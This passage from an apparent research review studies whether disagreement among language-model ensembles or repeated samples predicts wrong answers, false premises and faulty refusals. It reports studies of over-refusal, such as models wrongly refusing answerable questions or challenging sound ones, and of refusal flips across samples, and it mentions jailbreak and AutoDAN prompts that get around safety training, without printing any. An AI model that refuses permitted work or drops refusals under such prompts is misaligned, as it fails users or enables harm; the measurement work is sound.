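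Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to identify false agreements using the models' internal activity. It had an AUROC of 0.82 on the kind of data it was trained on, but only about 0.65 on new datasets.

### One hundred questions

Disagreement can be good evidence of an error even if agreement is weak evidence of a correct answer. Suppose models A and B, from different developers, each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. At the 60% rate that Kim and colleagues measured, the models would give the same wrong answer on about 7 of those 12.

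| | A is right | A is wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B agree | 72 | 7 | 79 |
| A and B disagree | 8 | 13 | 21 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

When the models disagree, A is wrong 62% of the time (13 of 21), about three times its usual error rate. Disagreement detects A's errors with an AUROC of 0.78. But the models agree on 7 of A's 20 errors, which make up 9% of the answers they agree on. If the errors were independent and random, only about 2% of those answers would be wrong. Disagreement multiplies the odds that A is wrong by 6.5, and agreement divides them by 2.6.

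*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a system for testing many models on the same software tasks, makes the same distinction. In one project, the developers tried a second model to save money, and its disagreement with the first model revealed the first wrong translation that had gone unnoticed.

The asymmetry is not a general law, however. In Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were logically related, choosing from three labels. The most common label among 100 human annotators counted as correct. The results for the models' majority vote were:

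| | Majority is right | Majority is wrong | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All nine agree | 290 | 29 | 319 |
| At least one disagrees | 430 | 251 | 681 |
| Total | 720 | 280 | 1,000 |

Here agreement was stronger evidence than disagreement. Agreement raised the odds that the majority was right from 2.6 to 10, while disagreement lowered them only to 1.7. Disagreement was common and not very informative because one dissenter among the nine models was enough to count. Even so, unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that unanimous votes from independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Kohli estimates that the nine models were equivalent to about two independent votes. In each of the three pairs with the most similar errors, the two models came from different developers.

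The number of answer options also affects how many shared errors a comparison can reveal. All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's sentence pairs, but on 22 of these they chose different wrong labels, so their disagreement still signaled a possible error. Models from different developers often disagree about whether to refuse a prompt, but because that decision has only two options, any two models that both get it wrong must agree.

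## Experiments on withholding answers when members disagree

A score that ranks wrong answers above right ones lets a system withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Some of the withheld answers would have been right, though, so a useful score has to raise accuracy without making the system withhold too many right answers.

### Selective answering

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading errors against a cost of rejecting a case. The modern version, *selective prediction*, works as follows:

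1. Give every question an uncertainty score.
2. Withhold the answers whose scores are above a threshold.
3. Measure the accuracy of the remaining answers.

Repeating this for every threshold gives a *risk–coverage curve*, which plots the error rate among the answered questions against coverage.

A developer has to set the threshold before the model is given real questions. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) use a separate set of labelled questions and choose the highest threshold that keeps the error rate among answered questions within a target. Suppose the target is 5% and there are 1,000 labelled questions. If the model gets 30 of the 600 least uncertain questions wrong, and including any more would push the error rate above 5%, the threshold is the uncertainty score of the 600th question.

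This fails when many wrong answers share the lowest possible score. Phillips and colleagues tested *semantic entropy*, which samples several answers from one model, groups them by meaning, and takes the entropy of the groups. For a small Qwen model, many answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold on the score can separate them, even though its AUROC for that model was fairly high at 0.844. For Ministral-8B on biomedical questions, none of the entropy scores could bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system withheld nearly every answer. Adding a classifier trained on the models' internal activity usually helped, but training it requires labelled answers.

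Phillips and colleagues studied single models, but unanimous ensembles have the same problem. In Kohli's experiment, 9% of the nine models' unanimous votes were wrong. A system that withheld answers based only on the number of dissenters could not be expected to get its error rate on the remaining answers below 9%, however many it withheld.

### Accuracy at 80% coverage

Manchingal and colleagues compared several scores, including their own credal score, by accuracy at 80% coverage. The credal score uses the lowest probability that any adapter gives to the leading answer. The three ensemble scores in the table rank the same answers, so they differ only in which ones they withhold. The single-model column gives the best of four scores computed from the original model without adapters. Two of those four are versions of semantic entropy.

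| Base model and dataset | Best single-model score | Mutual information | Predictive entropy | Credal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma, CoQA | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma, TriviaQA with passage | 72.5% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% |
| Gemma, TriviaQA closed book | 75.5% | 78.0% | 83.5% | 84.5% |
| Llama, CoQA | 77.5% | 81.5% | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| Llama, TriviaQA with passage | 90.5% | 87.5% | 94.0% | 92.0% |
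| Llama, TriviaQA closed book | 81.0% | 79.5% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
| Qwen, CoQA | 77.0% | 79.0% | 74.3% | 82.5% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA with passage | 79.0% | 84.0% | 90.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen, TriviaQA closed book | 62.0% | 59.5% | 66.0% | 62.0% |

The Gemma ensemble got about 195 of the 250 CoQA questions right and 55 wrong, and 80% coverage means withholding 50 answers. If those were chosen at random, about 11 would be wrong. The number was 20 when they were chosen by mutual information, 24 by predictive entropy and 25 by the credal score. With a perfect uncertainty score, all 50 would have been wrong, and accuracy on the remaining questions would have risen to 97.5%. Disagreement therefore helps, but 30 of the 50 answers withheld using mutual information were right, and the credal score identified only one more wrong answer than predictive entropy.

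The credal score beat mutual information in all 15 combinations of base model and dataset, including those with the two multiple-choice datasets, though often narrowly. It beat predictive entropy in 10 of the 15. Its advantage over mutual information is probably real, but neither it nor predictive entropy is clearly better than the other.

Fine-tuning also explains part of the large gaps to the single-model column. The adapters had trained on the same kind of question, and their answers differ from the original model's. For Gemma on TriviaQA with the passage, one fine-tuned adapter, scored with random variations of its weights, reached 90.0%, so fine-tuning accounts for most of the 19-point gap there. For Llama on CoQA, the same method reached only 75.0%, against 84.5% for the ensemble, so having several adapters mattered much more.

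### Committing to an answer when the passage is wrong

The credal commitment rule, under which one answer's lowest probability must exceed every other answer's highest, decides when to withhold without a threshold. Manchingal and colleagues applied it to whole meanings on CoQA, first with the right passage and then with a replacement that did not support the answer:

| Base model | Right passage: committed | Committed answers right | Wrong passage: committed | Committed answers right |
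| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 40.4% | 95% | 3.6% | 22% |
| Gemma | 47.6% | 96% | 3.6% | 33% |
| Qwen | 30.8% | 91% | 7.6% | 32% |

With the right passage, the ensembles' leading answers were right on 74% to 78% of all questions, and the answers the rule let through were much more reliable. With the wrong passage, the rule withheld nearly everything it should have, and the share of prompts on which the ensembles committed to an answer fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. Each condition had 250 prompts, and the three ensembles together still committed to 37 answers, of which only 11 were right.

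Thresholding an ordinary uncertainty score did almost as well as the credal rule. Manchingal and colleagues set each score's threshold to answer as many questions as the credal rule when the prompt contained the right passage. When it contained the wrong passage, the threshold on the ensemble's predictive entropy answered at most 8% of prompts, and the threshold on the original model's entropy at most 16%. The credal rule answered fewer of these prompts than the ensemble threshold on Gemma and Llama, but not on Qwen.

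The fall in commitment also reflects more than disagreement. The unexplored probability, which the method adds to every meaning's upper bound, rose from 0.36–0.51 with the right passage to 0.73–0.88 with the wrong one. Even five identical adapters would fail to commit if each spread its probability over many possible answers.

The same caution can also withhold many correct answers. On TriviaQA with the right passage, the rule allowed an answer on only 1% to 6% of questions, although the leading answers were right on 76% to 86% of them. One adapter had learned to write answers in lower case while the others capitalised them, so the search left most of the probability unexplored. With the wrong passage, the leading answers were still right more than half the time, but the rule allowed an answer on less than 1% of prompts.

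When the rule does not give a single answer, it returns a set of candidate meanings, which may be more useful to a reader than no answer. With intact inputs, the set contained the right answer on 76% to 91% of questions. The sets averaged about three meanings for Llama and Gemma and six or seven for Qwen.

Irrelevant text also makes single models withhold too many answers, as Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* They gave models documents from a search with each question. Without documents, Qwen2.5-7B refused none of the questions it could answer. With ten irrelevant documents, it refused 36% of them. Adding an uncertainty threshold raised the share of outputs that were right answers or justified refusals from 29% to 44%, but also raised the share of wrongly refused questions to 77%.

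To reduce wrongful refusals, Zhou and colleagues first checked the model's uncertainty without the documents. The system applied the threshold only if that uncertainty, and how the documents changed it, suggested that the model did not know the answer. This lowered wrongful refusals to 28% and raised the overall score to 52%. They measured uncertainty from repeated samples of one model, but the same check could be run on an ensemble.

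### When a wrong answer costs more

How much to withhold should depend on what an error costs. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs *k* points, and withholding earns nothing. If an answer is right with probability *p*, giving it earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is at least zero when *p* ≥ *k*/(1 + *k*). Manchingal and colleagues use the lowest member probability as *p*, so the system answers only if every member's probability meets this threshold.

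The threshold is 1/2 when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one (k = 1), and 4/5 when the penalty is four times the reward (k = 4). In the Diwali example, the lowest probability for the right meaning was 0.776. With k = 1, the expected gain is at least 0.776 − 0.224 = 0.552, so the system answers. With k = 4, the lowest expected gain is 0.776 − 4 × 0.224 = −0.12, so the system withholds the answer. A system that used the average probability, 0.817, would have answered in both cases.

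The commitment rule without a threshold made the same decision as the k = 1 rule on all but 9 of 2,250 prompts. If every adapter gives the same meaning more than half of its probability, any other meaning gets less than half from each adapter, even with the unexplored probability added, so the ensemble must commit.

For Llama on CoQA, raising *k* gave fewer and better answers. The last column of the table works out what each threshold would have earned per 100 questions if a wrong answer really did cost 4 points:

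| *k* | Threshold | Questions answered | Answers right | Points at a cost of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 54% | 93% | 35 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 40% | 95% | 30 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 28% | 97% | 24 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 16% | 100% | 16 |

Answering everything would have lost about 25 points, so withholding is worthwhile. But the threshold meant for a penalty of 4 scored the lowest of the four. The k = 1 threshold also beat the k = 4 threshold for Gemma and Qwen. This is because the lowest of five probabilities usually understates how often the answer is right. Using it protects against the case where the most pessimistic member is correct, but it also withholds many good answers. That protection might help on unfamiliar questions, where the adapters tend to be overconfident, but Manchingal and colleagues varied the penalty only on intact inputs.

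### Varying the question instead of the weights

An ensemble of fine-tuned models needs several training runs. Maheshwari and Raina avoided this by giving one music model each question with the answer options in four different orders, a method they call a *pseudo-ensemble*. They tested the model, TinyMU, which has 229 million weights, on 1,187 four-option questions.

Averaging the four predictions raised accuracy from 55.7% to 59.2%, because it cancelled some of the model's preference for particular positions in the list. With 21 orders of the answer options, accuracy reached 60.3%. Adding noise, compression and a small time shift to the recording raised it only to 57.2%. Changing the option labels from letters to numbers or other symbols lowered accuracy to 42.7%, because the model had trained heavily on A to D.

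To test abstention, Maheshwari and Raina plotted the error rate against the share of questions kept and measured the area under this curve, for which lower is better:

| Score | Area |
| --- | --- |
| Entropy of a single pass | 0.293 |
| Mean member entropy | 0.261 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.264 |
| Mutual information | 0.306 |

They conclude that the pseudo-ensemble ranks errors better than a single pass does. However, the area also falls when the model makes fewer errors. If *e* is the error rate, a random ranking has an area of *e*, and a perfect one, which withholds every error before any correct answer, has an area of *e* + (1 − *e*) ln(1 − *e*). The area therefore ranges from 0.443 (random) to 0.117 (perfect) for the single pass, and from 0.408 to 0.098 for the pseudo-ensemble. Single-pass entropy covers 46% of the distance from random to perfect, mean member entropy 47%, and mutual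 information 33%. So nearly all of the improvement seems to come from better answers rather than better ranking.

The members of a pseudo-ensemble have identical weights, so their disagreement cannot show that another training run would have produced a different answer. The results also come from one small model and one benchmark. That benchmark calls for further caution because TinyMU answered 50.7% of the questions correctly when the test was run without music.

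Shuffling options works only for multiple-choice questions. For open questions, *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) proposes asking the model each question twice, once directly and once broken into smaller steps. The system abstains if the two final answers differ in meaning, so this method needs no threshold either.

### Questions that rest on a false premise

All of these methods are meant to predict whether an answer is right, but some questions have no right answer. For example, "Why can astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon?" falsely assumes that they can. Five adapters might all reply that the wall is exceptionally long. They would disagree little, and the lowest probability would be high, so none of the rules above would withhold the answer.

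Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether a model's confidence distinguishes such questions from ordinary ones. The study covered five chat models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 14 billion weights. Each answered up to 300 questions from SelfAware, a dataset in which half of the sampled questions have a definite answer and half do not. Wagner then trained simple classifiers on two kinds of signal. One was output confidence, which combined the average log-probability of the answer's tokens with the entropy of the first token. The other was the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models:

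| Signal | Right against wrong answers | Answerable against unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output confidence | 0.64 to 0.84 | 0.54 to 0.67 |
| Internal activity | 0.59 to 0.88 | 0.97 to 0.99 |

Output confidence identified wrong answers fairly well but unanswerable questions poorly, partly because the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. Confidence was about equally low for wrong answers and unanswerable questions, so withholding answers below a confidence threshold would still have caught many of both.

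The near-perfect results for internal activity are also misleading, because SelfAware's unanswerable questions are often philosophical and use different vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87.

Wagner therefore ran a second test on CREPE, a collection of real questions from Reddit, using 500 with a false premise and 500 without. The questions' wording alone gave an AUROC of only 0.59. The models answered questions with false premises about as confidently as sound ones, so output confidence gave only 0.50 to 0.58. Asking a model directly whether the premise was false gave 0.64 to 0.67 for four models and 0.43 for the fifth. The classifiers trained on internal activity reached 0.69 to 0.73, and a simpler method based on the same activity reached 0.74 to 0.78. These scores are higher than those of the other methods, but far below the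 0.97 to 0.99 on SelfAware.

Telling a model to look for false premises also makes it challenge sound questions. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B explicitly challenged none of 120 false premises. With an instruction to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them, but also 57% of 120 sound questions. When Wagner used the internal signal to choose which questions got the instruction, the model challenged 42% of the false premises and 14% of the sound questions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) found a similar trade-off on four benchmarks, where methods that improved answers to questions with false premises consistently made answers to sound questions worse. Its explanation is that the fact-checking step often rejects premises merely because it cannot verify them.

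Wagner also proposes a policy with two thresholds, under which a system answers only if its confidence and answerability scores are both high enough. The aim was to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers. For Llama, the policy met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test set, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone. A single score that combined the two signals kept 13. These counts are small, and the two-threshold policy met both limits on only two of the five models.

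None of these experiments used an ensemble or repeated samples from one model, so they do not show whether disagreement would reveal a false premise. That may depend on how familiar the premise sounds. When Wagner asked Gemma about invented countries, output confidence alone detected the unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. Ensemble members might well make up different answers to such questions. A widespread misconception like the one about the Great Wall is harder to detect through disagreement, because adapters on one base model share its training on the same text about it.

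## Experiments on harmful prompts: members agree to refuse

Developers normally train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before anyone adds adapters to it, so the members of a LoRA ensemble also share that training. Manchingal and colleagues tested how such ensembles respond to harmful and harmless prompts, using the adapters they had fine-tuned on CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions about a passage. The 250 harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a 2023 collection of requests for dangerous or illegal help, and the 250 harmless ones came from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions.

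The table shows how often each ensemble committed to one answer, meaning that the answer's lowest probability under any adapter was higher than any other answer's highest probability. It also shows the average lowest probability of the leading answer and the average entropy of the original model without adapters.

| Base model | Committed, harmful | Committed, harmless | Lowest probability, harmful | Lowest probability, harmless | Original model's entropy, harmful | Original model's entropy, harmless |
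| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | 97.2% | 38.4% | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Llama | 71.6% | 30.4% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Qwen | 33.2% | 22.8% | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

When the ensembles committed to a response to a harmful prompt, that response was a refusal. Gemma's five adapters committed to refusing 243 of the 250 prompts. Manchingal and colleagues explain that safety training makes every adapter favour refusal. They conclude that neither commitment nor any uncertainty score can detect harm.

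The explanation is plausible for Gemma and Llama. The adapters had learned to give short answers about a passage, so their refusals must come from the frozen base model. They agreed more on harmful prompts than on the kind of question they had trained on. On intact CoQA questions, the ensembles committed to a first token only 24% of the time for Gemma, 30% for Llama and 20% for Qwen. (The harmful-prompt test seems to use first tokens too, since the explanation refers to adapters favouring the same one.) High agreement here therefore mostly shows that the base model's refusals survived five rounds of unrelated fine-tuning, and leaves open what would happen if each adapter had learned to refuse separately.

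### Harmful prompts and open-ended prompts

The two sets of prompts differ in more than harmfulness. AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, and AdvBench came out before these models, so the models' developers may have trained them on similar prompts. Dolly instructions are often open-ended. A good reply to "Suggest some names for a bakery" could begin with "Sure", "Here" or the first name on the list, so adapters that can all answer well can still spread their probability over many first tokens. Low commitment on the harmless prompts therefore doesn't necessarily indicate uncertainty about anything important.

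Models word refusals in a few stock ways. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) identifies refusals by a short list of openings, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot", "As an AI" and "No, I will not". Most of these begin with "I". An entropy of 0.02 means the original model puts at least 99.7% of its probability on a single first token, but part of that certainty comes from the stock openings.

A reply that starts like a refusal may not be one. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, made a small Qwen model begin its replies with a typical refusal opening on factual questions it had answered wrongly. The model refused in only about a third of these replies and went back to answering in the rest. A model that chooses the opening itself will probably follow through more often, but the result is a reason to check full replies.

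A related experiment shows how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, measured entropy while a model was reading a prompt. At each token, they computed the entropy of the model's next-token prediction from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Their best score for Llama and Qwen was the share of steps at which this entropy fell. For Gemma, whose entropy tended to rise on harmful prompts, they counted the steps at which it rose.

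Nikolenko and colleagues first compared harmful prompts with ordinary harmless ones, and the score picked out the harmful prompts with an average AUROC of 0.941 for Llama and Qwen and 0.759 for Gemma. They then switched to harmless prompts from JailbreakBench that were written to resemble harmful requests. The averages fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. These are below 0.5, so the harmless lookalikes tended to get higher "harm" scores than the harmful prompts. The researchers conclude that the score responds to how a prompt is built rather than to whether it is harmful.

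This does not directly test ensembles or refusals, because the score uses one model's entropy over the prompt, and the Llama and Gemma versions were pretrained models without chat training. But the AdvBench and Dolly experiment has the same weakness, and nobody has repeated it with harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. It would also be useful to test harmless questions with one obvious answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the ensembles committed on those as often as on AdvBench, that would suggest that commitment depends on how predictable the reply is.

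### Why low uncertainty is not a useful alarm

The claim that no uncertainty score can detect harm needs explaining, because if harmful prompts always had lower entropy, a system could detect them by flagging low entropy. On these 500 prompts, using low entropy as the sign of harm would give an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemma, 0.71 for Llama and 0.55 for Qwen. For Gemma, this would flag 97% of the harmful prompts and 38% of the harmless ones.

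It would be a poor alarm anyway. It goes off when the ensemble is already refusing and no warning is needed, and it would also go off on harmless questions with predictable answers. It does not go off on the more worrying cases, the 7 harmful prompts on which Gemma's adapters did not commit. The practical conclusion therefore holds, although these numbers do not establish it for every score. Manchingal and colleagues do not report mutual information for this test. It must usually be low for Gemma, because the lowest probability averages 0.93, but it could be high for Qwen.

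Repeated sampling from one model has the same problem. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a project that tried to detect *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The idea was that a jailbreak creates a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Five replies to the same prompt might then be a mix of refusals, harmful answers and hedges, giving a high semantic entropy.

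In tests on Llama and Qwen models, the detection method missed 85% to 98% of the harmful prompts. Between 73% and 97% of the misses occurred because the models refused consistently, in nearly the same words each time. A refused prompt counts as a miss, even though the reply did no harm, because the detection method was supposed to flag the prompt.

AI agents did nearly all the work on this project, including the design, code and writing, as part of a study of whether they could do research by themselves. Trehan and Chopra had to intervene because of degenerate outputs and statistically insignificant results. The detector was also very sensitive to its settings, such as how similar two replies had to be to count as having the same meaning. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the explanation fits the AdvBench results.

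### Wording or a real split in Qwen

Qwen does not fit the simple account. The original Qwen model was as certain on harmful prompts as the original Gemma model, with an entropy of 0.02, but its five adapters committed on only 83 of the 250 prompts, and the lowest probability averaged 0.25. A model can therefore be very confident about how its reply starts while adapters trained on top of it are not. Either the adapters worded their refusals differently, or some of them had stopped refusing.

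Different wording more likely explains much of the gap. If one adapter begins with "Sorry" instead of "I", that prevents a commitment, even if all five refuse. Qwen's adapters also varied more in other tests. On intact CoQA questions, the rule typically kept three possible first tokens for Qwen, and two for Gemma and Llama. When the passage was wrong, it kept 20 for Qwen, 13 for Gemma and 10 for Llama. Qwen also gained the most when the uncertainty score compared meanings instead of first tokens.

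There could also be a real split, with some adapters refusing and others complying. Training on short, direct answers may have weakened refusals, and could easily have done so unevenly because the adapters' training settings differed. In that case, the disagreement would be a valuable warning that fine-tuning had made refusals less reliable.

Manchingal and colleagues do not report how many adapters refused each prompt, so their figures are not enough to answer this question. Labelling each of the five written replies as a refusal or not, for all 167 prompts without a commitment, would answer it.

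### Filtering unsafe replies

An older result seems to conflict with this. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) found that withholding uncertain replies removed most of the unsafe ones. They used single models, not ensembles, and compared three versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The first was only pretrained. The second, Vicuna, was fine-tuned on about 125,000 shared chatbot conversations. The third went through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies people prefer.

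Each version replied to two sets of prompts that had succeeded in drawing harmful replies from models like these. AttaQ contains adversarial questions, and AutoDAN combines harmful requests with readable text meant to get around a model's safety training. One of the uncertainty scores was the negative log-likelihood of the whole reply:

score = −Σ log P(token)

The AUROC in the table shows how well this score ranks unsafe replies above safe ones.

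| Version of Llama 2 | AttaQ: safe replies | AttaQ: AUROC | AutoDAN: safe replies | AutoDAN: AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained only | 7.4% | 0.43 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| Vicuna | 54.1% | 0.44 | 11.5% | 0.68 |
| RLHF | 92.1% | 0.78 | 92.5% | 0.99 |

For the RLHF version, one threshold removed 99% of the unsafe AutoDAN replies but also withheld 10% of the safe ones. On AttaQ, removing 70% of the unsafe replies also withheld 30% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 AttaQ replies, 79 would be unsafe and 921 safe. The filter would withhold about 55 of the unsafe replies and 276 of the safe ones, so five out of six withheld replies would be safe.

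This is compatible with the AdvBench results because the two studies rank different things. Manchingal and colleagues compare harmful prompts with harmless ones. Tomani and colleagues compare safe replies with unsafe ones, and all of their prompts are adversarial. Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, and that only its refusals have low uncertainty:

| Prompt | Reply | Number | Uncertainty |
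| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | Refusal | 92 | Low |
| Harmful | Unsafe answer | 8 | High |
| Harmless | Ordinary answer | 100 | High |

Among the harmful prompts, high uncertainty identifies every unsafe answer, so the AUROC is 1. The same score has an AUROC of 0.04 for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Both results occur because the refusals are predictable. A developer who applied the filter to all 200 prompts would withhold the 8 unsafe answers and all 100 answers to the harmless prompts.

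Real numbers would be less extreme, but the example shows why it matters how many ordinary answers the filter would block. The 2024 safety test did not measure this because it contained no harmless prompts. Its 10% and 30% are shares of the safe replies to adversarial prompts. Most of those replies were probably refusals already, and withholding a refusal does almost no harm.

The connection is even closer in Tomani and colleagues' main results, which label replies using a keyword search for stock refusal phrases. "Safe" therefore means roughly "worded like a refusal", and the high AUROC indicates that replies worded like refusals are more predictable than other replies.

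Length may also contribute. The score is a sum over tokens, so longer replies tend to score higher. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a refusal of 30 tokens scores 1.5 and an answer of 300 tokens scores 15.4, although the two are equally certain per token. But length cannot be the only factor. Vicuna's safe replies to AttaQ were presumably often short refusals too, and its AUROC there was only 0.44.

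Vicuna's results also show that a model can learn to refuse without its uncertainty distinguishing refusals from other replies. Vicuna gave safe replies to more than half of the AttaQ prompts, but its uncertainty did not help identify the unsafe ones. RLHF seems to matter, perhaps because it makes refusals more confident and less varied, as Tomani and colleagues found it did for Llama 2's answers to ordinary questions. The comparison involves one small family of models from 2023, so it is weak evidence about how current models would behave.

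### Confident statements of ignorance

Abstentions can be as predictable as safety refusals. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 incorrectly and refused 147 for lack of knowledge. The refusals were "high-confidence" text, fluent and assertive statements that the model did not know the answer. Kazei points to the most probable examples, so this description may not fit all 147 equally well.

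The probability of a text measures how predictable its words are, so a model can be nearly certain that it will write "As of my last update, I have no information about this" precisely because it lacks the information. A system that withholds low-probability text would let this reply through, which is harmless, but it would also let through many wrong answers. The most probable wrong answers had an average probability of about 0.95 per token, compared with 0.90 for correct answers.

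The model's abstentions were also a poor guide to what it did not know. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year. It never abstained on obscure questions about earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, although it got about two thirds of them wrong. Kazei concludes that signs of a recent date triggered the refusals, not uncertainty about the answer.

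Five adapters trained on this model would probably all abstain on the recent questions and all answer the obscure ones. A disagreement score computed over "answer" and "abstain" would then be low for both groups. A score computed over the answers themselves might do better on the obscure questions, because the adapters could name five different actors. Comparing answers can therefore reveal that the adapters should have abstained, even when they all agree to answer. This check isn't available for safety refusals, as the nerve-agent example showed.

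### The missing experiment

None of these studies tests whether disagreement shows that a refusal is wrong. Manchingal and colleagues used an ensemble, but did not train it to refuse and did not score over-refusals. The other studies used single models. A brief search found no study that fine-tunes an ensemble on refusal data and compares its members' disagreement with labels of which prompts it should refuse.

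The experiment would be fairly cheap, since training an adapter for the AdvBench test took about an hour on one graphics processor. It could work as follows:

1. Train several adapters on examples of refusals and helpful answers, starting from a model that has not learned to refuse. Train a second ensemble on the same data, starting from a chat model that already refuses.
2. Give both ensembles harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes, with a label for each prompt, "refuse" or "answer", fixed in advance.
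3. Sample many full replies from every member and label each reply as a refusal or an answer.
4. Compute mutual information over those two options, so that differences in wording do not count.
5. Check whether it is higher where the majority decision is wrong, separately for over-refusals and under-refusals.

Comparing the two ensembles would show how much of the members' agreement comes from sharing a base model, and whether members disagree more when each learns to refuse independently.

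XSTest would be a reasonable source of prompts, because its 450 prompts include both unsafe requests and harmless ones that look similar. The replies need careful labelling, since people don't always agree on what counts as a refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), three people judged whether replies to the XSTest prompts were refusals, and they agreed with one another on 89.7% to 95.3% of them.

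Automatic judges can do most of the labelling, but they may label too many replies as refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared the majority vote of three automatic judges with that of three people on 50 replies. The votes matched on 45, and in the other five cases only the automatic majority labelled the reply a refusal. Such errors would inflate the count of over-refusals. The written guidelines for the human judges would be worth reusing. Under them, a reply is a refusal if it declines the central request, even implicitly, but not if it attempts the request with warnings or says that the request is impossible.

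The sampling could follow *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), which collected 25 outputs for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. To obtain unambiguous examples, that study discarded every prompt on which fewer than 80% of the outputs clearly refused or clearly complied. An experiment on disagreement should keep those prompts, since members are most likely to split on them.

If every member has a 50% chance of refusing a prompt, their observed refusal rates over 25 replies each will still differ, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The estimated mutual information will then be slightly above zero even though the members are equally likely to refuse, so the analysis has to subtract the amount expected by chance.

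Disagreement also has to predict errors better than a simpler score, the distance of the average refusal probability from one half. Both scores will mark a three-to-two split as doubtful. Mutual information improves on the simpler score only if prompts on which the members contradict one another (like prompt C in the earlier example) have a different error rate from prompts on which every member is undecided (like prompt B).

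A small difference between the two scores would be hard to detect with XSTest alone. If the majority were wrong on 45 of the 450 prompts, an AUROC of 0.70 would have a standard error of about 0.045. That is precise enough to show that disagreement predicts mistakes better than chance, but probably not to distinguish 0.70 from 0.65. Splitting the 45 mistakes into over-refusals and under-refusals would make each estimate less precise.

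## Observed variation: refusals that change between samples, training runs and developers

Without that experiment, the closest evidence comes from studies that keep the prompts fixed and count how often refusals change. The change can come from random token sampling, a new fine-tuning run, or a switch to another developer's model. Only the last two can show ensemble disagreement, because repeated sampling involves a single model.

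### Repeated samples from one model

Larsen's test of refusal stability, described earlier, covered 876 harmful prompts and four chat models with 7 to 12 billion weights. The random seeds in it control only the choice of tokens, so a model's weights stay the same across its 20 replies to a prompt. A prompt counts as a flip if its replies did not all get the same label (refusal, partial answer or full compliance). The first four columns of percentages compare five replies at one temperature, and the last compares all 20:

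| Model | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | All 20 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% | 26.3% |

Over all 20 replies, the average is 24.9%. Many of these flips are between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting partial answers as refusals lowers the average to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance lowers it to 17.8%.

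Random token choice explains more than half of the flips at temperature 1. With five replies each, the average flip rate rises from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1, so about 12 of the 19 percentage points come from the higher temperature. The last column is higher partly because 20 replies give more chances for one to differ. A model that refuses each time with probability 0.98 would give mixed results in about 10% of sets of five replies and about 33% of sets of 20. Subtracting another column from the last one therefore doesn't give the share due to temperature.

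At temperature 0 the seed should make no difference. The remaining flips probably come partly from tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors, which can change which token is chosen when the choice is close. All five replies were identical for 73.4% of the prompts with Llama, but for only 17.6% with Qwen2.5.

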